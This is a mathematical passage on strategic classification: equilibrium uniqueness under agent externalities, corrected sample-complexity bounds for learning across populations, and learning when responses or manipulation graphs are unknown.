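Requiring strong convexity in condition 1′ fixes the lemma. When the second derivatives are continuous, it is enough to check that the Hessian of Φ has only negative eigenvalues at every allowed combination of true and reported features. Because features lie in a closed, bounded box, the eigenvalues stay at least a fixed distance below zero for each population size. There are finitely many sizes, so a single μ works for all of them.

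Without strong convexity the learner may still use a cover, but it needs more centres. In the example, the shifts under two models ω and ω′ differ by at most |ω − ω′|^(1/3). This is a Hölder condition, which bounds the difference by a power of the distance between the models. To keep this difference within 0.01, each model needs a centre within 0.000001 of it, whereas with η = 1 a distance of 0.01 would be enough. For weights of norm at most 1, the logarithm of the number of centres rises from about 5.3 to about 14.5 per feature. Since the sample size grows with this logarithm, losing the Lipschitz property roughly triples one term of the bound but does not make learning impossible.

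### Externalities that dampen or amplify manipulation

The modulus can change greatly with the number of agents, and the direction of the change depends on whether manipulation by some agents discourages or encourages manipulation by others. An example is the case where each agent has one feature and α = 1.

First suppose that every pair creates an externality of 0.5(uᵢ + uⱼ)², as in the example with two agents. For positive shifts this is half of the externality in the bank example. With a marginal gain of 0.6, an agent stops raising its report when

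0.6 = 2uᵢ + Σ (uᵢ + uⱼ).

If all k agents shift by the same u, the right side is 2ku, so u = 0.3/k. A single agent shifts by 0.3, two agents by 0.15 each, and eleven by 0.027 each. The shift per agent shrinks because the number of pairs grows. If the externality were divided by k − 1, as it is in Hossain and colleagues' experiments, each agent would shift by 0.15 in any population of two or more.

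Now suppose that manipulation is easier to get away with when others do it too, so that each pair has an externality of −0.1uᵢuⱼ. A negative externality is a benefit. The curvature of Φ is weakest when all agents shift together, and

μ = 2 − 0.1(k − 1).

| Agents | μ with discouragement | Shift relative to a lone agent | μ with encouragement | Shift relative to a lone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
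| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |

With 20 agents who encourage one another, the equilibrium is still unique but very sensitive to ω. If g = 1, raising ω by 0.01 raises every report by 0.1, as long as no report has reached its limit. A lone agent's report would rise by 0.005.

With 21 agents, μ is zero, so uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, and larger populations can have several equilibria. Suppose 31 agents all have a true feature of 0.5 and a marginal gain of 0.2. If they all shift by u, each agent's marginal utility is 0.2 − 2u + 3u = 0.2 + u. Everyone reporting 1 is an equilibrium because marginal utility is positive at u = 0.5. Everyone reporting 0 is another because marginal utility is negative at u = −0.5, where matching the others is worth more than a higher score. Everyone reporting 0.3 is a third because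 marginal utility is zero at u = −0.2. Even a learner who knows every utility exactly cannot tell whether these agents will all report 1 or all report 0.

*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) brings together results of this kind for agents linked by a network. When agents encourage one another and all are linked, the paper's condition for uniqueness becomes harder to meet as the population grows, and in the example above it allows at most 20 agents. The corresponding condition for agents who discourage one another does not depend on the number of agents. If each pair in that example had an externality of +0.1uᵢuⱼ instead, μ would be 1.9 for any population of two or more.

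### Audits and crowding

Hossain and colleagues' models of audits and crowding both need condition 1′, because neither externality is convex.

For audits, the externality between two agents on one feature is β/(k − 1) × uᵢ²uⱼ². Hossain and colleagues prove uniqueness for β < α. They divide each agent's cost equally among its k − 1 pairs, so that it is enough to check one pair at a time. Apart from the common factor 1/(k − 1), the second derivatives of a pair's cost and externality are

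- 2α + 2βuⱼ² for agent i's report and 2α + 2βuᵢ² for agent j's,
- 4βuᵢuⱼ for the two reports together.

The cross term lowers the smaller eigenvalue most when both agents exaggerate as much as the feature allows, uᵢ = uⱼ = 1. That eigenvalue is then 2(α − β), so the calculation also gives the strong version of the condition, with μ at least 2(α − β).

That figure can be very conservative. In the earlier audit example with two applicants, α = 1 and β = 0.9, so μ is at least 0.2. But neither applicant gains by exaggerating more than 0.5, whatever the other does, so the learner can restrict the calculation to exaggerations between 0 and 0.5. This raises the guaranteed modulus to 1.55 and cuts the bound on η by a factor of almost eight.

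For crowding, the externality on one feature is β/(k − 1) × exp(−v²), where v is the difference between the two agents' reports. With two agents, the correct limit for a unique equilibrium is β < α/2, not β < α/√2 (about 0.71α) as the preprint by Hossain and colleagues states. When both agents report the same value, the second derivative of their combined cost and externality is 2α − 2β in each report, and the mixed derivative is 2β. The eigenvalues are therefore 2α when the reports move together and 2α − 4β when they move apart, and the second is positive only if β < α/2. The error comes from one entry of the printed Hessian, which contains 2v² + 1 where symmetry requires 2v² − 1. Hossain and colleagues last revised the preprint in February 2025, and there seems to be no published correction.

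The mistake matters because uniqueness really does fail between the two limits. Let α = 1 and β = 0.7, which satisfies the printed condition, and take two applicants with a true feature of 0.5 and a marginal gain of 0.2. Subtracting one applicant's first-order condition from the other's gives

2v = 2.8v × exp(−v²),

so either v = 0 or v² = ln 1.4, which makes the reports differ by 0.58. Their average is 0.6 in every case. The three equilibria are:

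| First applicant reports | Second applicant reports |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0.89 |

In the two mirrored equilibria, the applicants move their reports apart to escape the crowding. If they start from truthful reports and take turns responding, whoever moves first ends up with the higher report. Two people with identical records then get very different scores, and their features don't determine who scores higher.

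For k agents, the same calculation gives the limit α(k − 1)/k, which is 0.5α for two agents, 0.67α for three and 0.75α for four. The printed condition is therefore sufficient for populations of four or more, but not for two or three. A learner whose populations vary in size can use β < α/2, which is sufficient for every size.

### Influence that runs one way

Real populations are more likely to violate symmetry than the other conditions. For example, many people may imitate a well-known applicant who pays no attention to them. If agent j affects agent i's incentives differently from how i affects j's, no potential function has the exact property used above.

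The bound on η doesn't need a potential. Its derivation uses the gradient of Φ, but agent i's part of that gradient is the slope of its own utility in its own report. Parise and Ozdaglar therefore work directly with the list of these slopes. Their condition, strong monotonicity, is the inequality that the derivation took from strong concavity: when reports change, the slopes must change in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to μ. They show that this condition guarantees a unique equilibrium that is Lipschitz in the parameters of the game. When a potential exists, strong monotonicity is equivalent to strong concavity of the potential.

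Suppose one applicant likes to imitate another, who prefers to stand out. Their marginal utilities are

- ω − 2u₁ + u₂ for the imitator,
- ω − 2u₂ − u₁ for the other applicant.

The two cross effects have opposite signs, so there is no potential. But they cancel when the slopes are multiplied by the shifts and summed, which leaves a modulus of 2. The unique equilibrium is u₁ = 0.6ω and u₂ = 0.2ω. The reports move by about 0.63 per unit change in ω, within the bound of √2/2 (about 0.71).

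Parise and Ozdaglar also give a condition that suits populations with a few influential members. It limits the total influence on any one agent but not the influence that one agent has on others. For example, a single trendsetter's shift might encourage every other agent with strength 0.1, while those agents affect no one. The total influence on each follower is then 0.1 however many followers there are, and the equilibrium is unique. When all pairs of agents encouraged each other with the same strength, the guarantee ended at 21 agents.

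### Agents who do not know one another's features

A Nash equilibrium assumes that every agent can work out its best response, but this may depend on other people's true features, which applicants rarely know. Hossain and colleagues address this objection by allowing agents to misjudge each other. Let bᵢ be the error in agent i's estimate of the others' true features, and let Λ be the most that the externality can change per unit change in those features. At the full-information equilibrium, agent i believes it could gain at most 2Λ‖bᵢ‖ by changing its report.

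The result is reassuring if agents ignore small gains, but it limits only the gains they perceive, not how far their reports move. The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier example with an externality of 0.5(u₁ + u₂)², the two agents each shift by 0.15. If each underestimates the other's true feature by 0.1, each thinks the other is exaggerating by 0.25. The bound then allows a perceived gain of 0.4, but neither agent sees a change worth more than about 0.002.

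The argument for η gives a more useful bound. If the errors change the slope of each agent's externality by at most e, and each agent responds to the others' actual reports using its own mistaken beliefs, the reports settle within e√k/μ of the full-information equilibrium. In the example, e = 0.1 and μ = 2, so the two reports together move by at most 0.071. The actual combined movement is 0.035, because each agent shifts by 0.125 instead of 0.15. Under the crowding externality these errors have no effect, because crowding depends only on what others report.

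Both results assume that each agent knows the others' reports, but applicants to a university usually submit without seeing each other's forms. They might learn from experience over several years, though whether they reach equilibrium depends on how they adjust. If agents take turns to respond, each response raises the potential Φ, and if Φ is strongly concave, the reports converge to the unique equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that the reports can fail to converge when all agents respond at once.

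For instance, take 31 agents with a true feature of 0.5, a marginal gain of 0.6, α = 1 and an externality of 0.1uᵢuⱼ for each pair. In the unique equilibrium, everyone reports 0.62. Suppose that each year everyone responds to the previous year's reports, starting from truthful reports. They all report 0.80 in the first year. This makes exaggeration less attractive, so they all report 0.35 in the second year, then 1 in the third. After that they alternate between 0.05 and 1. A learner who computes the loss at 0.62 is therefore using reports that never occur, even though the equilibrium is unique and moves smoothly with the model. Parise and Ozdaglar's condition on total influence rules out such cycles, but it doesn't hold here, because it requires the total influence on each agent to be below 2 and the total is 3.

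### Whether the learner can know the externality

The learner needs the cost and externality functions to compute the equilibrium of each sampled population. Hossain and colleagues assume that the learner knows both and leave open how to estimate them from observed reports.

The modulus again determines how much a mistake matters. For two agents with the externality β(u₁ + u₂)² and a marginal gain of 0.6, a learner that believes β is 0.4 when it is actually 0.5 predicts a shift of 0.167 instead of 0.15, which is a minor error. For the 20 agents who encourage each other with strength 0.1, with a marginal gain of 0.02, a learner that believes the strength is 0.09 predicts a shift of 0.07 instead of 0.2. A 10% error in one parameter makes the learner miss almost two thirds of the shift, however many populations it samples.

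In experiments on synthetic data, Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier that accounted for the cost but ignored the externality. It did worse than one that accounted for both, and the gap was larger when costs and externalities were stronger. They suggest that the first classifier was trained for more extreme manipulation than occurs, since the externality in these experiments discourages manipulation.

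An externality is harder to handle when it depends on the model. In Hossain and colleagues' utility, the externality depends only on the agents' true and reported features, so a learner could in principle measure it under one model and use it for another. Sommer and colleagues show that in their market the equilibrium price of each feature is proportional to the weight the classifier puts on it, so prices observed under an old model are wrong for a new one. The learner can compute the new prices if it knows every agent's budget, and they assume it does during training.

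But those prices can jump. Sommer and colleagues show that the price with the highest revenue is always the most that some buyer can afford to pay per unit. A small change in the classifier can change which buyer's limit sets the price. Suppose one applicant needs 1 unit to reach the threshold and has a budget of 2, while another needs 1.5 units and has a budget of 1.2. The seller earns 2 either by charging 2 per unit and selling only to the richer applicant, or by charging 0.8 and selling to both. If the university raises its threshold by 0.01 units, the lower price brings in slightly more, and both applicants get in. If it lowers the threshold by 0.01 instead, the higher price brings in more, and the poorer applicant is rejected. The poorer applicant's purchase changes from nothing to about 1.5 units over a tiny range of thresholds, so no useful η exists there, even for a learner who knows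 exactly how the market works.

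## The bound for populations of varying size

When the equilibrium is unique and changes gradually with ω, each population has a single loss under each model, and similar models give it similar losses. Hossain and colleagues use these facts in Theorem 3, which covers linear scores with weight vectors of norm at most r. Let ω̂ be the model with the lowest average loss on n sampled populations, and ω* the model with the lowest risk. If n is large enough, the risk of ω̂ is at most ε above that of ω*, with probability at least 1 − δ.

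The learner needs to know the agents' true features, gains, costs and externalities, so that it can compute the equilibrium under any model. The loss must also change by at most λ per unit of score. The 0–1 loss doesn't meet this condition, but the ramp loss does, with λ = 1. The ramp loss is 0 for scores at least half a point on the correct side of the boundary, 1 for scores at least half a point on the wrong side, and linear in between.

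### Making populations of different sizes comparable

Populations of different sizes are lists of different lengths, so they are awkward to treat as draws from one distribution. Hossain and colleagues therefore always draw k_max agents, where k_max is the largest possible size, and use only the first k, where k is the population's actual size. If k_max is 300, a cohort of 120 applicants is padded with 180 spare applicants who don't take part. In the proof, the spare agents report their true features and are left out of the loss. This doesn't change the distribution of the agents who do take part, and the n padded populations are independent and identically distributed.

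The loss of a population is the average over its participating agents:

L(ω) = (1/k) Σ ℓ(⟨ω, xᵢ′⟩, yᵢ),

where xᵢ′ is agent i's equilibrium report under ω. If ℓ lies between 0 and 1, so does L, whatever the value of k.

The bound requires weaker assumptions than this sampling model makes. It would still hold if larger cohorts attracted weaker applicants, or if applicants in the same cohort resembled one another, as long as whole populations were drawn independently from one distribution.

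### How far the loss moves when the weights move

Let pᵢ be agent i's equilibrium report under ω, and qᵢ its report under another model ω′. The difference between its two scores has two parts:

⟨ω, pᵢ⟩ − ⟨ω′, qᵢ⟩ = ⟨ω − ω′, pᵢ⟩ + ⟨ω′, pᵢ − qᵢ⟩.

The first part comes from weighting the same report differently. A report has d features between 0 and 1, so its norm is at most √d, and this part is at most √d × ‖ω − ω′‖. The second part comes from the agent changing its report and is at most r‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖.

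The population's loss depends on the average of these changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖ over k agents is at most ‖p − q‖/√k, where p and q contain all the agents' reports. The curvature argument for the equilibrium showed that ‖p − q‖ is at most (G√k/μ) × ‖ω − ω′‖, where G is the largest gain per point of score and μ is the modulus of strong concavity. The two factors of √k cancel, so the average loss changes by at most Λ‖ω − ω′‖, with

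Λ = λ(√d + rG/μ).

### From a finite set of models to the whole class

As for ordinary linear models, the next step is to cover the permitted weight vectors, so that each is within ζ of a centre. The lecture notes *Packing and Covering Numbers* give the volume argument behind the earlier count of centres. We add centres to the ball of radius r as long as each new one can be more than ζ from all the others. When no more will fit, every weight vector in the ball is within ζ of a centre. The balls of radius ζ/2 around the centres don't overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius r + ζ/2. Comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2r/ζ)^d centres, which is at most (3r/ζ)^d if ζ ≤ r.

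For the risk of ω̂ to be within ε of the best, it is enough that every model's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its true risk. The proof allows ε/4 for sampling error at the centres and ε/4 for the step from a model to its nearest centre:

- *The step to a centre.* The risk and the empirical risk each change by at most Λζ, so the gap between them grows by at most 2Λζ. Setting ζ = ε/(8Λ) makes this ε/4.
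- *Sampling error.* Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the n population averages, gives each centre a chance of at most 2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = 2 exp(−nε²/8) of missing its risk by ε/4 or more.

With this ζ there are at most (24rΛ/ε)^d centres. By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most

2 (24rΛ/ε)^d exp(−nε²/8).

This is at most δ once

n ≥ (8/ε²) × [ln(2/δ) + d ln(24rΛ/ε)].

The condition ζ ≤ r means that ε can be at most 8rΛ, which is true in any case of interest.

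### Errors in the published formula

The formula above differs from the one in the paper. Both the first version by Hossain and colleagues and the published one print

n ≥ (8/ε²) ln(e/γ) + d ln(16(λ(d + ηr)γ/ε).

The most serious error is a misplaced bracket, because the factor 8/ε² should multiply both logarithms. The failure probability δ is also missing from the right-hand side, where the first logarithm has γ instead. The second logarithm also contains γ, left over from a step where it meant the radius of the cover. In the paper's Lipschitz lemma, γ is a bound on second derivatives.

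The proof also has smaller slips. It starts with (2r√d/ζ)^d centres but drops the factor r√d when it substitutes for ζ. At some steps it measures the distance between weight vectors in the 1-norm, although the cover uses the Euclidean norm. Using the Euclidean norm throughout changes the d inside the logarithm to √d.

These corrections don't affect the method of proof, but they matter to anyone using the formula to plan a sample. For d = 5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, r = λ = G = 1 and μ = 2, the printed formula gives about 3,200 populations if the first γ is read as δ and the second is left out, whereas the corrected formula gives about 28,900. Increasing the number of features, d, from 5 to 10 adds about 40 populations under the printed formula and about 28,000 under the corrected one.

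### How many populations the bound asks for

Testing one fixed model to within 0.1 takes 185 populations at the same confidence. The whole class requires about 157 times as many. A factor of 16 comes from estimating the risk at each centre to within ε/4 instead of ε, and a factor of almost 10 from the number of centres.

Part of the requirement of 28,900 populations comes from looseness in the proof, which divides the allowance of ε/2 equally between sampling error and the step between models. Giving 0.45ε to sampling error and 0.05ε to the step lowers the requirement to about 10,900. This split needs a finer cover, but the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of centres. Choosing the centres better would help much less. *Packing and Covering Numbers* also shows that any cover needs at least (r/ζ)^d centres, and the lecture notes *Metric entropy* describe such upper and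 lower bounds as quite tight. With the equal split, even a cover of that minimum size would reduce the requirement by only about 4,400 populations.

The modulus μ has surprisingly little effect:

| Modulus μ | Λ | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 28,900 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 34,900 |
| 0.0001 | 10,002 | 61,700 |

Dividing μ by 20,000 makes the equilibrium 20,000 times as sensitive to the model but only doubles the required sample size, because Λ appears inside a logarithm. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the requirement from 28,900 to about 127,000. The learner still needs a positive μ, because if the equilibrium can jump, Λ is infinite and the formula gives no sample size.

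The range of the loss also matters more than μ. Hossain and colleagues state the theorem for any Lipschitz loss, such as the hinge loss, but they assume in the Hoeffding step that losses lie between 0 and 1. With five features and r = 1, scores can be as low as −√5, so the hinge loss can reach 3.24. The required sample size grows with the square of the range, so it rises to about 303,000.

No university will ever have 28,900 cohorts to learn from, and with 1,000 populations the bound only guarantees an ε of about 0.48. But a learner that has the agents' true features and knows how they respond doesn't have to observe whole populations. If agents are independent draws from one distribution, it can divide a large pool of them into groups and compute each group's equilibrium. With an average of 20 agents per group, 28,900 groups take about 578,000 agents. The learner has to know how population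 sizes vary, and it can't use these groups to detect anything that affects a whole cohort at once, such as a published guide to the model.

Fewer populations are enough if each agent has little influence on the others. Suppose all populations have 200 agents, and replacing one agent changes the total loss of its population by at most 3 under every model in the cover. McDiarmid's inequality can then replace Hoeffding's at the centres, and the number of populations required falls from 28,900 to about 1,300.

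### When the largest population size matters

The largest population size k_max doesn't appear in the corrected formula, but it can still affect μ. Hossain and colleagues remark that their sample size depends on k_max implicitly, through the equilibrium Lipschitz constant η. They define η for a population of k_max agents, so it can be as large as G√k_max/μ. Averaging the loss over k agents should divide this by √k, but their proof loses this reduction by replacing 1/√k with 1. For μ = 2, keeping the full η in the corrected formula would raise the required sample size from 28,900 to about 36,400 when k_max is 1,000, and to about 49,750 when it is a million.

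The cancellation works if each population's constant is G√k/μ, where k is that population's size. If μ is also the same for every size, k_max drops out completely. Hossain and colleagues' models of audits and crowding have a common μ because they divide the externality between each pair of agents by k − 1.

If μ depends on the size, the bound has to use the smallest μ of any population that can occur. If the earlier example of agents who encourage one another applies separately to each of five features, the requirement grows with k_max:

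| Largest population | Smallest μ | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 28,900 |
| 11 | 1 | 29,600 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 34,900 |
| 21 | 0 | No guarantee |

k_max has little effect until it reaches the size at which uniqueness can fail, and then it determines whether there is a bound. But large populations need not rule out a bound if they are rare. For example, if only 1% of populations have more than 20 agents, the learner can leave them out of its calculations, and they add at most 0.01 to the excess risk.

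When agents discourage one another and the externality isn't scaled, μ grows with the population. The smallest populations then determine the bound.

### Average loss and total loss

Hossain and colleagues define the optimal classifier as the one that minimises the expected sum of losses over the agents in a population, but their theorem is about the average loss. These goals differ when populations vary in size, because the average gives every population the same weight. An agent in a population of 10 therefore counts for a hundred times as much as an agent in a population of 1,000.

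The difference can change which model is best. In the earlier threshold problem, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correct label is positive from 0.5 upwards. Suppose 60% of populations have 10 agents, who can each raise their score by up to 0.2. The other 40% have 1,000 agents, where the risk of an audit stops all manipulation. A threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7 then has an error of 0.7 − t in small populations and t − 0.5 in large ones.

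| Threshold | Error in small populations | Error in large populations | Average error per population | Expected wrong decisions per population | Error per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 80 | 0.197 |

The best threshold is 0.7 if each population counts equally and 0.5 if each agent does. A learner that minimises the average loss over populations would choose 0.7 and make about 67 times as many wrong decisions as it would with 0.5. More data would only make it more likely to choose 0.7. The theorem doesn't cover the 0–1 loss, but the same conflict can arise with smooth losses.

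Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial assigns treatments to whole hospitals or schools. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 3 per cluster but 1.4 per person. The paper calls cluster size informative when outcomes depend on it. Cluster size will often be informative with strategic agents, because externalities make manipulation depend on how many others take part.

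Which average to use depends on what the learner wants to achieve. Kahan and colleagues suggest the average per person for a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, but say the average per cluster may also be of interest when a trial aims to change how individual doctors prescribe antibiotics. A university that wants to misjudge as few applicants as possible should use the average per agent. A company that supplies one model to many schools and wants it to work well in a typical school might use the average per population.

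Counting agents makes the bound weaker. The total loss of a population can be anywhere from 0 to k_max, so the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is divided by k_max². An error of ε per agent is an error of εm in the total, where m is the average population size, so the sample needed for one fixed model grows by a factor of (k_max/m)². In the threshold example, m is 406 and this factor is about 6. Changing ω can also change the total loss by up to k_max × Λ per unit, so the cover must be finer. With the Λ from the baseline case (d = 5 and μ = 2), these population sizes raise the required sample size from 28,900 to about 197,000.

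The factor is much larger if big populations are rare. Suppose 1% of populations have 1,000 agents and the rest have 10. The average size is then 19.9, and testing a single model takes about 466,000 populations instead of 185. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because half of all agents are in the large populations and a sample of 100 populations has a 37% chance of including no large ones. But much of the increase comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance and reduces the number of populations needed to about 20,000.

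An alternative is the pooled ratio: the total loss over all sampled populations divided by the total number of agents in them. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* writes the corresponding average as a mean over clusters, with each cluster weighted by its size relative to the average size. Dividing by the number of agents doesn't change which model comes out best, because that number is the same for every model. It does make the estimated error more stable. Suppose the learner samples 100 populations to test the threshold of 0.7, and ignore sampling error within each population. It expects 40 large populations but might easily get 35 or 45:

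| Large populations in the sample | Total loss per population, divided by 406 | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.172 | 0.196 |
| 40 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 45 | 0.222 | 0.198 |

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't show this advantage. Let θ be the true error per agent. The pooled ratio reaches θ + ε exactly when the sum, over all populations, of

(total loss) − (θ + ε) × (population size)

is at least zero. Each term has mean −εm and lies in an interval of length k_max, so the probability is at most exp(−2nε²m²/k_max²), the same as for the total loss. The cover is a little smaller, because the pooled ratio changes by at most Λ per unit change in ω. The requirement in the threshold example is therefore about 175,000 populations instead of 197,000. If all populations have the same size, the pooled ratio equals the average loss and the original bound applies.

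### Finding the model with the lowest empirical risk

The theorem is about the model with the lowest empirical risk, but finding that model is a separate problem. Even with a single agent, the response can turn a convex problem into a non-convex one. Suppose a qualified applicant has a true feature of 0.5, with α = g = 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the score and 1. The applicant reports 0.5 + ω/2, so the score is 0.5ω + 0.5ω² and the loss is

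(0.5ω + 0.5ω² − 1)².

Between ω = −1 and ω = 1, the loss is highest at ω = −0.5 and falls to 0 at ω = 1, but only to 1 at ω = −1. Gradient descent that starts at −0.6 moves left and ends at −1, the worse endpoint. Without a response, the loss would be (0.5ω − 1)², and gradient descent would reach ω = 1 from any starting point.

Hossain and colleagues work out the gradient that such a method needs. For a population of k agents it is

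(1/k) Σ ℓ′ᵢ × [Jᵢᵀω + xᵢ′],

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of agent i's loss with respect to its score. The term xᵢ′ is the direct effect of changing the weights while the report stays the same. The matrix Jᵢ contains the derivatives of agent i's equilibrium report with respect to the weights, so Jᵢᵀω is the effect that comes through the response. The equilibrium usually has no closed formula, but it satisfies the standard optimality conditions for maximising the potential inside the box of permitted reports. Differentiating these conditions gives Jᵢ wherever the equilibrium has a derivative.

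A learner that stops before minimising empirical risk still has a useful guarantee, because uniform convergence covers every model in the class. The true risk of the model it found is within ε/2 of that model's empirical risk. If that empirical risk is τ above the lowest in the class, the true risk is at most τ + ε above the lowest true risk in the class, though the learner usually doesn't know τ.

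With very few features, the learner can avoid gradient descent by computing the empirical risk at every centre of the cover and choosing the centre where it is lowest. This model's risk is within ε of the lowest in the class. For r = λ = G = 1, μ = 2 and ε = 0.1, there are at most 360 centres for one feature and about 211,000 for two. For five features there are about 120 trillion, and the learner must compute the equilibrium of every sampled population at each one.

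*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard in the original two-player game of strategic classification. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of local-search problems with no known efficient solution. The learner in this game can accept or reject each point in a finite set independently, and a local optimum is a classifier it can't improve by changing its decision on one point. The proof relies on arbitrary classifiers, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is for linear scores and smooth equilibria.

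### What the experiments measure

Hossain and colleagues tested gradient training on synthetic data with two classes. At each step, they drew k agents from the training set, computed their equilibrium under the current classifier and updated the weights. They measured the validation loss in the same way, on groups of k agents at equilibrium. The cost was the squared distance, and the externality was the one from the bank example, divided by k − 1. They repeated this for several values of k and several strengths of the cost and externality, averaging each result over 15 random datasets.

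Training and validation losses fell together, which they take as a sign that the classifier generalises. Of the two baselines, the classifier trained on truthful reports did worse in nearly every setting. It did especially badly when costs and externalities were weak, because agents could then manipulate freely. Larger populations improved its performance but made no clear difference to the other baseline, which ignored only the externality.

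These results support the training method, but they don't test the theorem's rate, which describes how fast the gap between empirical and true risk shrinks as the number of independent populations grows. The experiments kept k fixed within each run and repeatedly drew groups from the same training set, without varying the number of populations. A direct test would train on 100, 400 and 1,600 separate populations of varying size and check whether the gap halves each time.

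Hossain and colleagues also noticed that the gap between training and validation loss seemed to shrink as costs and externalities became stronger. The bound does not explain this, since raising μ from 2 to 20 reduces the required sample only from 28,900 to about 28,200. A more likely reason is that losses vary less from one group to another when agents manipulate less. A bound based only on the range of the loss can't reflect this.

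## When the response is unknown or the records are already manipulated

The bounds for single agents and for whole populations both require agents' true features and a known response map. An organisation that has used a model for years often has neither, because its records contain the features applicants reported and it can only guess how applicants would respond to a different model. Sometimes it can collect the missing information, but in other cases some error remains no matter how much data it collects.

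### Accepting everyone for a while

The simplest fix is to collect new data under a model that ignores features. Agents have no reason to misreport if the learner accepts everyone or, as Cohen and colleagues point out, if it rejects everyone. If the learner knows how agents respond to a model, it then needs no more agents than a learner that had their true features from the start.

Rejecting everyone is rarely useful, because many organisations learn outcomes only for the people they accept. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this kind of feedback, named after a learner who must taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten. One of the paper's methods accepts every agent for m rounds and then commits to a linear rule that accounts for manipulation. Accepting everyone adds a loss proportional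 to m. The remaining estimation error adds a loss of about 1/√m in each later round, or T/√m over T rounds. The two losses balance when m is about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a bank that expects a million applicants would have to lend to the first 10,000 unconditionally.

Harris and colleagues' other method keeps a selective rule in place and learns only from reports that must be truthful. An agent who moves stops at the decision boundary, so any accepted report strictly beyond the boundary is genuine. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.50, only reports of exactly 0.50 are in doubt. The method's regret over T agents grows only as √T, but with a constant of about (1 − s)^(−d), where d is the number of features, s is how far agents can move, and feature vectors have norm 1. For s = 0.5 and ten features, the constant is about 1,000, so this guarantee becomes better than the d × T^(2/3)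 guarantee for accepting everyone only after about a trillion agents.

### Agents who manipulate anyway

A constant model reveals true features only if the decision is the agents' sole reason to misreport. Under the earlier crowding externality, agents also misreport to move away from each other. For example, if two applicants have true features of 0.5 and 0.6, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, their unique equilibrium reports are 0.38 and 0.72 even when the university accepts everybody. Under the audit externality, both would report truthfully.

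Agents may also prepare for a later model. Someone who will apply again next year with the same record has a reason to improve it now, even if the university accepts everyone this year. Cohen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each agent arrives once and responds only to the current rule.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who cannot see the current model and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, in which each model's weight shrinks by a factor γ per round. Suppose γ = 0.5, and a university that has long used a cutoff of 70 starts accepting everyone without announcing it. After four years of accepting everyone, the old cutoff still has a weight of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant with a true score of 69 expects to gain 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125 from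 coaching that adds one point. The coaching costs 0.1, so the applicant buys it. Such applicants stop buying coaching only after a fifth year. Announcing the change would stop them at once, but it would not stop applicants who plan to reapply.

Even when agents know that the model is constant, we have to assume that they report honestly, because every report leads to the same decision and they are indifferent. This assumption is reasonable if misreporting has any downside for them at all. Shao, Xie and Yang show that it matters in online learning. If agents who cannot get accepted may misreport anyway, the number of mistakes a deterministic learner makes can grow by a factor proportional to the graph's in-degree, which is the largest number of true features that can lead to the same report.

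### An unknown manipulation graph

A learner that sees agents' true features may still not know how agents can change them. A lender may know a customer's credit score but not whether the customer would find it easier to get another credit card or to change jobs. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true manipulation graph is one of K known candidates. The learner sees an agent's true features x and deploys a rule that accepts every report except x. The agent then picks one of its other possible reports at random, and the learner observes which one it picked.

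The loss of a candidate graph is the probability that it gives the wrong set of possible reports for an agent. The strategic risk of any rule is at most this loss plus the rule's risk computed as if the candidate were the true graph. A learner that finds a graph with low loss can therefore use the methods for known graphs.

One observed move per agent is not enough to estimate a graph's loss without bias. Suppose no two agents have the same features and there are two possible misreports, A and B. In one world, every agent can make both. In another, a random half of the agents can make only A and the rest only B. In both worlds, each observed move is equally likely to be A or B, so any estimate based on these moves has the same expected value. Yet the graph that allows everyone both misreports has a loss of 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

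Checking candidates against the observed moves detects missing arrows but not extra ones, because a graph with too many arrows can explain every move. Cohen and colleagues therefore use the number of arrows as a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler candidates. The argument has two steps:

- *Missing arrows.* An agent has at most Δ possible misreports, so the expected number of missing arrows per agent is at most Δ times the probability that the graph fails to explain a move. The learner can estimate that probability.
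- *Extra arrows.* If a candidate has no more arrows per agent than the true graph, its extra arrows cannot outnumber its missing ones.

The learner considers every graph and rule that together explain all the moves and classify all the sampled agents correctly. It chooses the pair whose graph gives those agents the fewest arrows. In the second world above, it prefers the true graph to the graph that allows both misreports because the true graph has half as many arrows.

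If a perfect pair exists, this method needs a sample of order (V log Δ + Δ log K)/ε, up to further logarithms, where V is the VC dimension of the class. For V = 10, Δ = 100 and K = 1,000, the two terms in the numerator are about 46 and 691, so most of the sample is needed to identify the graph. Cohen and colleagues also give a case where the true graph may depend on the sample and (log K)/ε agents are not enough, even though each agent has only one possible misreport.

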